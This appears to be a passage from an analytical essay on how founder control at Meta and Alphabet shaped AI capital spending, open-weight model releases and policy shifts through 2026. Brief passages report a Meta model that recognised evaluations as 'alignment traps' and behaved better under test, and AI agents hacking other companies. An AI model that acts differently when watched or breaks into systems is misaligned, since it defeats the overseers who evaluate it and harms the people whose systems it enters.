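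| Metaverse | At most $5 billion a year | Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023 |

Zuckerberg largely met investors' demands on staff and partly met them on capital expenditure, but he did the opposite of what they wanted on the metaverse, the project that had frightened them most. Investors who were unhappy about the metaverse could push down Meta's share price, but they could not choose which costs he cut. Once he had restored profits by other means, the pressure eased and the metaverse project continued.

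By February 2024 Zuckerberg was calling the efficiency measures permanent. Meta's shares rose more than 21 per cent after it reported a 25 per cent increase in quarterly revenue (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Reality Labs' losses kept growing each year until 2026, when Meta forecast that they would fall to between $18 billion and $19 billion, and then to about $15 billion in 2027. Meta is spending the money mainly on AI.

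Nobody could outvote Mark Zuckerberg, but Meta's collapsing share price and falling revenue probably led him to cut the budget. He kept investing in the metaverse, which would have been much harder to defend in November 2022 if investors could have replaced the board.

### The turn to superintelligence

Meta's capital expenditure was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025, according to a September 2026 Fortune article. The company forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. The midpoint of that range is nearly twice the 2025 figure and 5.6 times the annual budget that Gerstner proposed.

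Zuckerberg describes the goal as superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also offered some researchers nine-figure pay packages. In October it said employee pay would be the second-largest cause of its rapid cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

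Zuckerberg's case for building early is that Meta should be ready if superintelligence arrives soon and can use the capacity elsewhere if it does not. In October 2025 he told analysts that the core business could profitably use much more computing power than it was getting, according to Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race*. A simplified model shows how much depends on this fallback. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives soon, D what Meta would lose by being unprepared, K the cost of the capacity, and r the fraction of K that Meta would recover by using the capacity for advertising and recommendations. Building early makes sense when

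p × D > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × K.

Suppose K is $140 billion and p is one in five. If Meta could recover half the cost, being unprepared would have to cost it more than $280 billion to justify the spending. If it could recover 90 per cent, the threshold would be only $56 billion, about 3 per cent of Meta's market value in October 2026. These inputs are illustrative. Advertising results give investors some evidence about r, but they have very little about p or D and have to rely on Zuckerberg's judgment for those.

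### How the market reacted

Investors have not objected consistently. Meta's planned spending only increased, but its largest share-price moves after quarterly reports included both gains and losses. The table mixes after-hours moves with next-day moves, which can differ by several percentage points.

| Report | Spending announced | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $35–40 billion for 2024, up from $30–37 billion | Down about 16% after hours |
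| July 2025 | $66–72 billion for 2025, with another large rise in 2026 | Up about 11% the next day |
| October 2025 | $70–72 billion for 2025, with faster growth in costs in 2026 | Down 11% |
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion for 2026 | Up as much as 10% after hours |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion for 2026 | Down 8–9% |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion for 2026, with "aggressive" investment to follow in 2027 | Down more than 7% the next day |

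Meta reported good results in April 2024, with revenue up 27 per cent, but it raised its spending forecast for the year and warned of a further increase in 2025 (Meta, 2024). Its shares fell, which Adweek (2024) attributed to the rising cost of AI. Less than three months earlier, investors had rewarded Zuckerberg for promising lasting thrift. He told analysts on the April call that Meta's shares had often been volatile while it was investing in a new product that did not yet make money.

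Meta's shares rose after its July 2025 earnings report, even though Zuckerberg had made the expensive Scale AI deal less than two months earlier. Revenue had grown 22 per cent, and Meta's forecast for the next quarter was better than analysts had expected.

Objections were more specific in October 2025. Scotiabank analyst Nat Schindler wrote that Meta would need "a bevy of new revenue streams" to justify its spending. The British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown complained in its note *Meta (Q3 Results): AI costs ramping* that there was little clarity about what the new AI lab would deliver. It also noted that Meta's spending would grow faster than even its most aggressive competitors'. Mint compared Meta with Microsoft and Alphabet, which announced more AI investment on the same day but had cloud businesses with paying customers for it.

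A one-off tax charge makes that fall harder to interpret. Meta's tax bill for the quarter was $19 billion, an effective rate of 87 per cent, which left a net profit of $2.7 billion. Earnings were $1.05 a share and would have been $7.25 without the charge, which implies a charge of about $16 billion. Analysts had expected $6.72. Operating income, which is calculated before tax, also beat expectations. Some investors may have reacted to the headline profit, but the spending forecast better explains an 11 per cent fall, because the charge had little bearing on future earnings.

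Three months later Meta forecast a much larger increase in spending, and its shares rose. *Meta stock climbs on Q4 earnings beat* reported quarterly revenue of $59.9 billion against an expected $58.4 billion, and Meta promised that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the spending. Investors apparently did not object to AI budgets in general and were willing to fund the data centres as long as profits kept growing.

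Investors' mood changed again in the spring. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a post on a market blog, reports that Meta's shares fell 8 to 9 per cent after each of the next two reports, in April and July. It suggests that investors were rewarding Meta for its products and penalising it for their cost. finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026) lists JPMorgan's rating as neutral on both 30 April and 30 July. By October the bank recommended the shares.

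In October 2026, Meta's shares initially rose in after-hours trading. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, then told analysts that Muse, the AI agent Meta had launched in September to carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel, needed so much computing power that adding users would require significant investment. She expected Meta's computing efficiency to improve more than tenfold over the next year, but total serving costs to rise anyway. The shares lost almost all of their gain, and by the following day they were well below where they had started.

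Spending again explained only part of the fall in Meta's shares. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was down 2.4 per cent when Meta was down 6.6 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta sehr schwach*, so roughly a third of Meta's fall matched the wider market's. A few hours before the results, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case, CNA's *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs* reported. Meta had also just announced its non-voting shares.

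Bank analysts were much more positive than the investors who were selling Meta's shares. At least 13 brokerages raised their price targets. Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank thought investors were coming to see computing capacity as an asset that earns revenue. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan called the quarter the first in which Meta's investments in AI infrastructure and products had paid off. If he was right, the payoff came two and a half years after the first big fall in Meta's share price over AI spending.

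### What the falls changed

The 2022 collapse in Meta's share price led the company to reduce its spending forecast, but none of the falls between April 2024 and July 2026 did. Three months after the April 2024 fall, Meta raised the lower end of that year's range to $37 billion. After the October 2025 fall, it forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion, and it raised the lower end by $20 billion during 2026.

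Zuckerberg might have carried on spending even without special voting rights, because investors were putting much less pressure on him than in 2022. Revenue was growing by more than 20 per cent a year instead of shrinking, and each share-price fall of around 10 per cent came after large gains. At about $651 in October 2026, the shares were still worth more than seven times their 2022 low.

Zuckerberg also lost money by continuing to spend. The 6.6 per cent fall in Meta's share price in October 2026 cost him about $16 billion on paper, and other shareholders about $100 billion.

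### Microsoft and Amazon spend as much without founder control

Founder control is not necessary for AI spending on this scale. Microsoft and Amazon both plan to spend more than Meta, and neither has a founder with super-voting shares. Microsoft planned about $190 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and Amazon planned about $200 billion, which it raised to about $220 billion in July. Their chief executives, Satya Nadella and Andy Jassy, answer to boards that outside investors could replace. Amazon's free cash flow had also turned negative by the time Meta's did.

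This rules out the claim that only an unaccountable founder would spend so much, but Zuckerberg's control may still make a difference at Meta. A better comparison would be a company with Meta's business and one vote per share, but none exists. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing capacity to other businesses, a difference from Meta that matters a great deal to investors.

A cloud provider can sign customers before a data centre is finished, and if its own AI products disappoint, it can rent the capacity to others. Investors can follow its contracts and cloud revenue each quarter. Meta has no cloud business of comparable size, so it has to earn back its spending through better advertising and products that barely existed when it ordered the chips. Its planned 2025 capital expenditure was 37 per cent of expected revenue, which Mint described as the highest proportion among the largest technology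 companies.

Meta's investors therefore have to take more on trust, and this is when Goshen and Hamdani expected control to matter. If Meta had feared its shareholders, it might have spent heavily on recommendation systems, where it could show results, and less on a superintelligence lab with no settled product. It might also have built more slowly or signed up outside customers first. These are reasonable guesses, but nothing investors did between 2024 and 2026 shows they would have forced such changes. They bid up the shares in July 2025 and January 2026, when they already knew about the lab and the spending.

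Competition could also have led Meta to the same budget. A Meta board that cut AI spending in 2025 would have risked falling behind Google and OpenAI, and shareholders might have objected to that as well. The metaverse is stronger evidence that Zuckerberg's control changed Meta's spending, because no large competitor was spending on the same scale, an investor had publicly asked for a cap, and the market's disapproval was unusually clear.

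### The returns so far

Most of the returns Meta claims from AI are in advertising. Meta (2026) told investors in October that AI was already bringing in "substantial incremental advertising revenue" by keeping people on its apps longer and improving recommendations and ad sales. A year earlier, Zuckerberg said better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5 per cent in a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10 per cent more ads than a year before and charged 14 per cent more for each, and its revenue grew 26 per cent to $64.6 billion.

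None of this isolates the effect of the new spending. Revenue had also grown 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, when capital expenditure was a little over half as high, and demand for advertising depends on many things besides AI. In its statement, Meta gave no dollar figure for the additional revenue, but acknowledged that its investments in Meta Superintelligence Labs would take longer to produce returns than those in the core business.

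Profit has grown much more slowly than revenue. Quarterly revenue rose by $13.4 billion, while costs rose by $11.0 billion, excluding a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. On the same basis, operating income rose by only $2.3 billion, or 11 per cent, and the operating margin fell from 40 to 35 per cent.

These figures do not yet include most of the cost of the data centres, because accountants spread it over the equipment's useful life. If that life averaged seven years, $140 billion of spending in 2026 would add $20 billion a year to expenses until 2033. Meta will need to keep growing to maintain its current profit.

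The new products are very small by comparison. Muse had 2.5 million daily users after about six weeks, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's October 2026 note, *Meta (Q3 Results): strong quarter, spending still a question*. That is roughly one in 1,450 of the 3.64 billion people who use a Meta app each day. Hargreaves Lansdown considered it a strong start, with better engagement and retention than Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, had at the same stage. It cautioned, however, that the early users were among Meta's most valuable and might not be typical. Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion in the quarter from sources other than advertising, up 59 per cent from a year earlier. This was still less than 2 per cent of revenue, so the new revenue streams that Schindler asked for have hardly begun.

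In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital expenditure of $34.9 billion exceeded the $32.8 billion in cash its operations generated. Free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. According to finanzen.at, this was the first negative figure since the company's 2012 listing. Meta still had $82.5 billion in cash and securities, but its net debt, including leases, had risen from $6.6 billion to $29.6 billion in a year.

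This gives investors some leverage that they did not have in 2022, when Meta was buying back its own shares, because a company that needs outside money has to persuade somebody to provide it. To raise $30 billion, Meta would have to sell about 46 million shares at $651 each, or 60 million at $500. The more shares it sold, the smaller every existing shareholder's part of the profits would be, including Zuckerberg's. The non-voting shares would let him raise the money without losing votes, but investors could still refuse to buy at the price he wanted.

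## Open-weight releases as a founder's decision

Publishing an AI model is a harder decision to correct than building too many data centres, since Meta can stop building and rent out the ones it has. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta let anyone download its main models. In April 2026 it released a new one without making it available to download, and in August it began publishing models again. It is hard to find investors who objected to Meta giving away its models, although a common account holds that Zuckerberg's votes let him give away expensive technology against investors' wishes.

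### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Most developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can copy the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Zuckerberg calls this open source, although Meta does not publish its training data and has usually restricted commercial use.

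The first cost is lost revenue, because a customer who has the weights does not have to pay the developer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) says that Meta's Llama models gave it influence over other developers while rivals captured more revenue by selling access. Meta gave up less than those rivals would have, because it earned its money from advertising.

The second drawback is that Meta loses control of the model. A closed developer can patch a model when people find a way around its safeguards, and can ban customers who misuse it. Meta can do neither with a published model, as Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued in November 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military was using Llama to develop AI tools. Meta replied that such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way to stop it.

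Suppose that a model helps criminals cause h dollars of damage a month, that its developer discovers this after t months, and that people would go on using the model for T months. If a closed developer withdraws the model at once, the damage is h × t. If the developer has published the weights, it is h × T, so publication adds

h × (T − t).

With damage (h) of $10 million a month, discovery (t) after three months and a useful life of three years, publication adds $330 million in damage. But if a rival publishes an equally useful model m months after the first release, criminals could use that one instead, and the damage after that date would have happened anyway. Publication then adds only h × (m − t), or nothing if m is smaller than t. If m is six months, it adds $30 million. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how soon a rival would publish an equally useful model.

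### The case for giving Llama away

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, and Meta could not undo the leak. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, except companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, a group that included only a few of Meta's largest rivals.

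Zuckerberg made his fullest business case for open weights in July 2024, in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, he wrote, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If many developers used Llama, they would produce tools, efficiency improvements and chip designs suited to it, which would benefit Meta. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, which suppliers then adopted as a standard. He also expected competition to be so close that releasing one model would not give away a large lead. Selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's.

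A company with dispersed shareholders could have made the same argument, because it doesn't require investors to accept a loss for the public good. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports an even more commercial explanation from sceptics, who thought Meta had come late to AI and was trying to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. If the sceptics were right, the policy hurt OpenAI and Google more than it hurt Meta, and shareholders had good reason to like it.

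Zuckerberg had never promised to release every model's weights. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop open releases if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible. He left that judgment to Meta and gave no test that outsiders could apply.

### Closing the models and opening them again

The July 2024 letter came with Llama 3.1, the high point of the open policy. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed developers. Meta postponed a larger version, the 2-trillion-parameter Behemoth, from April to June and then to the autumn at the earliest. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*, the model had not improved enough to justify a launch. Zuckerberg then hired Alexandr Wang and set up the new superintelligence lab.

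On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said his thinking had not changed much. He gave safety as one consideration, but also said that some models had become too large for most people to run and that sharing those might mainly help competitors.

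Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, in April 2026 without its weights. It offered an API only to selected partners in a private preview, so the model was even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

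He kept the promise in August with Muse Glimmer, which Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* reported can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. In October Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark itself, but by then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

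| Release | Model | Can outsiders download it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Researchers only, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Yes, with a separate licence for the largest companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters | Yes, on similar terms |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes, but Meta held back Behemoth |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Yes, under a standard open-source licence |
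| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Yes, with a separate licence for larger API sellers |

Meta only partly returned to its old policy in 2026, publishing its second-best model, whereas in 2024 it had published its largest.

The terms are tighter as well. Any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Llama's threshold of 700 million users affected a few very large companies, while this one affects almost any established hosting company. Meta can now let individuals use the model for free and still ask businesses that resell it to pay. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, sets no such limit.

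Meta had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, so the decision does not show which mattered more to Zuckerberg. Meta stood to lose more by releasing the weights in 2026 than in 2023, because it had spent far more on the lab and hoped to sell what the lab made.

### The safety argument for publication

Zuckerberg explained his return to open models in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published alongside Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will hold most of the power. If one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, he wrote, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He also argued that the police and the army would get more out of the same models than criminals because they would have more computing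 power. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

He had a recent example from computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict security work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Such Chinese models also support the argument that m is small, because if they are nearly as capable as the American ones, a criminal gains little from Muse Spark Open.

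The argument is weaker for biology, where a defender cannot send out a software update. Zuckerberg wrote that there were few precedents for judging how likely an AI-assisted attack was, and proposed that developers adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerged. A developer of closed models can do so by restricting the model that caused the harm, but Meta could only keep its next model closed. The published model, and any smaller models that others had trained from it, would remain in use.

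Meta took two steps that reduce this risk. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify it, and said the model had passed its release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). It had also run Muse Spark as a closed product for six months, when it could learn about misuse and still withdraw the model. But neither step protects against someone retraining the weights to remove the safeguards. Pre-release tests can also overstate a model's safety. The Decoder reported that the original Muse Spark often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps" and justified honest behaviour by pointing out that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be misleading, which is more serious when the developer cannot withdraw the model.

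Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, rejected the whole argument. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, but said only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's models.

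### What investors said about open weights

The closest thing to an investor objection came up on Meta's February 2024 earnings call, when Zuckerberg acknowledged that some people had questions about how Meta benefited from publishing the results of its research and computing power. He gave mostly commercial reasons: outside developers made the models safer and cheaper to run, Meta's products could more easily use an industry standard, and good researchers preferred to work on open projects.

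Analysts complained much more about AI spending without a visible product than about open weights. Giving models away makes that problem a little worse because Meta cannot easily charge for them, but the complaints continued after Meta began moving away from open releases.

Shareholders did not use the ballot to contest Meta's policy on open releases either. Anyone who disliked the policy, or Zuckerberg's hint in July 2025 that he might abandon it, had until about December to submit a proposal for the May 2026 meeting, but the only AI proposal on that ballot concerned training data.

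Share prices give little evidence of what investors thought about open weights. Meta's stock rose 6 per cent after it announced the closed Muse Spark, according to Quartz (2026), but the whole market jumped that day because President Trump had suspended attacks on Iran, as Claw Times (2026), a minor news site, noted. The rise therefore may not reflect relief that Meta had stopped giving its models away. When Meta went back to publishing weights with Muse Glimmer in August, its shares rose 1 per cent before the market opened. Investors may not have cared much whether Meta published its weights.

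There is very little evidence that Zuckerberg defied his investors by publishing Llama. Almost none of them objected to open weights, and the few recorded doubts were commercial. Silence is usually weak evidence at a company where outsiders cannot win a vote, and some large funds may have complained in private. But Brad Gerstner and many others publicly attacked the metaverse in 2022, when Zuckerberg's control was just as secure, so investors were willing to object publicly.

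Most objections to Meta's release decisions came from people who were not shareholders. According to Time, California's SB 1047 and the ENFORCE Act in Congress would both have limited which systems companies like Meta could publish. Technology executives and venture capitalists campaigned against such rules, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *Life After Llama* reported that when Meta closed Muse Spark, the complaints came from developers who had built projects on Llama.

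Investors had little reason to object to open-weight releases on safety grounds, because the victims of misuse bear most of the damage. A shareholder who cares about returns would weigh Meta's revenue and influence against the much smaller damage to the company, as Zuckerberg would if he thought only of his shares. Giving every Meta share one vote would not by itself have given the victims a representative in the decision.

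### Gemma and Gemini

Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of the votes, but Google chose a different policy. It sells access to Gemini, its main family of models, without releasing the weights. In February 2024 it began publishing the weights of a smaller family called Gemma, built from the same research. The first two Gemma models had about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model, released in March 2025, had 27 billion, one-fifteenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

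Google's business explains most of the difference. Its cloud division rents computing power and sells Gemini to companies, so publishing Gemini's weights would let Amazon or Microsoft sell the same model. Gemma gives students and small developers a reason to learn Google's tools without much reducing Gemini sales. Google's cloud division also distributes Muse Spark Open, so Google can earn money from developers who want open weights without publishing its own best model.

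Publishing weights does not require a controlling founder. Microsoft and Nvidia, which have one vote per share, have both published models. Among founder-controlled companies, Meta published its flagship model in 2024, while Google keeps its own closed. Since Muse Wonder, Meta's policy looks much more like Google's, although the model Meta gives away is about 30 times the size of Google's largest Gemma 3 model.

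### Who could have stopped either change

Zuckerberg closed and reopened Meta's models as chief executive, and he pointed out in his August essay that the heads of all the leading AI developers have extensive authority over releases. His votes kept his position secure while he changed course. Llama 4 had disappointed, Behemoth was late, and the expensive Scale AI deal had yet to produce a model. A hired chief executive might then have had to explain to a nervous board why the company was dropping a strategy he had called the path forward a year earlier. Zuckerberg announced the change in a short letter. Nobody outside Meta can tell how hard his colleagues argued for or against it, but no director or shareholder could have kept the old policy against his wishes.

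The timing would have made a shareholder vote useless in any case. Meta kept the weights of its new model closed in April and published those of another model in August. Shareholders meet only once a year and must submit proposals months before the meeting, and even then the proposals are only requests.

In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them. This gives people other than Zuckerberg a formal part in the decision for the first time, though he can replace the directors.

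Governments review open models less than closed ones. The Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. European law is stricter. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

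A later board, or a later owner of Zuckerberg's shares, could keep the weights of every future Meta model private but could not withdraw Llama 3.1 or Muse Spark Open. Anyone with two high-end Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open at home, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Shareholders who replace a bad chief executive can usually limit the damage by reversing his decisions, but an objection to releasing a model's weights can have an effect only before the release.

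## Alphabet, where the controlling founders do not run the company

Outsiders can easily attribute Meta's AI decisions to Zuckerberg, because he is the controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive, and he usually announces them himself. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes, John Hennessy chairs the board and Sundar Pichai runs the company. Page and Brin have latent control, which is power they always hold but seldom exercise in public. Their influence on AI is harder to trace because nearly every decision comes from managers whom they could replace but have chosen to keep.

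### Two directors on a salary of one dollar

Page was chief executive of Google from 2011 and of Alphabet from 2015, when Brin became Alphabet's president. Both gave up these posts in December 2019, and Pichai, who already ran Google, became chief executive of Alphabet too. The founders stayed on the board. Alphabet describes them in its 2026 proxy statement as employee directors and pays each $1 a year. Neither is on its list of executive officers. Brin's biography in the proxy statement lists no job after 2019, although he has worked on Gemini for much of the time since 2023.

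Page also chairs the board's Executive Committee, which can act on "certain high-level business and strategic matters". Its other members are Brin and Pichai, making it the only standing committee without independent directors. The committee did not meet in 2025, although it seems the natural place for the founders to direct the company. The full board met eight times that year, and Alphabet's attendance figures imply that each founder attended at least six of those meetings. The independent directors also hold sessions without the founders.

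The founders may have considerable influence despite this thin record. Suppose Pichai wants to spend $120 billion on data centres and the founders want to spend $200 billion, but they would overrule him only if his budget differed from theirs by more than $30 billion. If Pichai knows this, he proposes $170 billion and they accept it. Their votes have added $50 billion to the budget, though they never overruled him. If Pichai had wanted to spend $180 billion anyway, their votes would have changed nothing, and the public record would look the same. An outsider could tell the two cases apart only by knowing what Pichai would have done on his own.

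### The founders' return after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers feared that it would draw people away from the search engine, a business worth $149 billion a year. Page and Brin met with executives several times that December. They reviewed the company's AI product strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add more chatbot features to search, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald republished.

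The report relied on two unnamed people and does not explain what "approved" meant. The founders may have had the final word, or they may have encouraged plans that would have gone ahead anyway. Tabahriti noted in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Pichai had asked them to come. He may have wanted advice from two experienced computer scientists, an endorsement of an expensive change of direction from the people who can dismiss him, or both, and the meetings alone don't show which.

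Brin's later work is better documented. He told an audience at Stanford in December 2025 that he had felt he was "spiraling" in retirement and had started going in to work once Google's offices reopened (Fortune, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that he was there three or four days a week. He was also reportedly involved in some hiring, which is a manager's power (Fortune, 2025).

The most direct document is a memo that Brin sent in February 2025 to hundreds of people at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini. The Verge published it in full in *Google's co-founder tells AI staff to stop "building nanny products"*. Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people). He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. He also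 wanted staff to use Google's own AI to write code faster and to stop building "nanny products", his term for AI products with so many filters that they showed a lack of trust in users.

The memo did not change Google's rule of three days a week in the office, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune. Formally, Brin could only recommend, whereas an instruction from Zuckerberg would have been company policy. An engineer might still reasonably give more weight to a recommendation from a man who can help replace the chief executive. The memo shows that a controlling founder pressed the Gemini team for speed and fewer restrictions, but nobody has published evidence that it changed a particular filter or release date.

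There is less evidence of Page's involvement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that Page was getting involved "in more strategic ways". Fortune's account of his remarks also credited the founders' return with helping to secure the resources to train very large models. Hassabis has direct knowledge, but he benefits from those resources and had little reason to criticise the founders in public.

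### DeepMind's bid for independence

Page was chief executive when Google bought DeepMind, a small London laboratory, in 2014. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Elon Musk may have prompted the purchase by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

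DeepMind's leaders later negotiated with Alphabet for more independence. Their options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

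Alphabet could have refused DeepMind independence even without super-voting shares, because any parent company can decline to give up a subsidiary. The founders' votes would have mattered more if the founders had favored independence, because managers who opposed it could not have resisted them for long. Even then, other shareholders could have sued the directors for giving away control of a valuable laboratory.

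Neither founder's view of the talks is public. The LessWrong review says the founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai but were not active enough at the company to offset his focus on the nearer term. If that was also true in 2021, DeepMind may have lost because the only people who could have overruled Pichai were not paying close attention. Outside shareholders could not have made them pay attention or acted in their place. This is speculation, and the book leans towards Hassabis's side of the dispute. Mallaby interviewed him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

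The refusal preserved the founders' control over the laboratory. A non-profit has no shareholders to elect its board, so under that structure Page and Brin could not have used their Alphabet votes to choose who ran DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, which moved the laboratory further from the independence its leaders had wanted.

### The weapons pledge

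In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Pichai responded with AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out weapons.

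Page and Brin controlled Alphabet both when Google made the pledge and when it withdrew it, so their control alone cannot explain either decision. Shareholders voted on neither. Employees won the pledge by threatening the company's ability to keep its engineers, and that kind of pressure works under any share structure. By 2025 competitors had loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI, which had no controlling founder, removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November.

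At the time of the protest, Brin told staff that it would be better for peace if the world's armed forces worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defence contractors, the New York Times reported in 2018. He may therefore have welcomed the 2025 change, but no public document or named source connects him or Page with it.

Google could withdraw the pledge with a blog post because it was a voluntary policy. Such pledges are also voluntary at companies with one vote per share. Founder control meant only that the directors did not have to worry about losing their seats. Few large investors would oust a board over military contracts, so this protection probably made little difference.

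### Capital expenditure and the market's judgment

In July, Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. The midpoint is about 2.2 times what the company spent in 2025. Hennessy writes in his letter to shareholders in the proxy statement that the board oversees these investments, so Page and Brin have a formal role as two of its ten directors. The only other public link between the founders and the budget is the remark about resources attributed to Hassabis.

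As at Meta, founder control is not needed to explain the budget, and Alphabet also has a large cloud business, which Meta lacks. Alphabet's investors had little to complain about before the July fall. By the June 2026 meeting, the shares had returned 126 per cent in a year, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). A board facing a real threat of replacement might well have approved the same budget.

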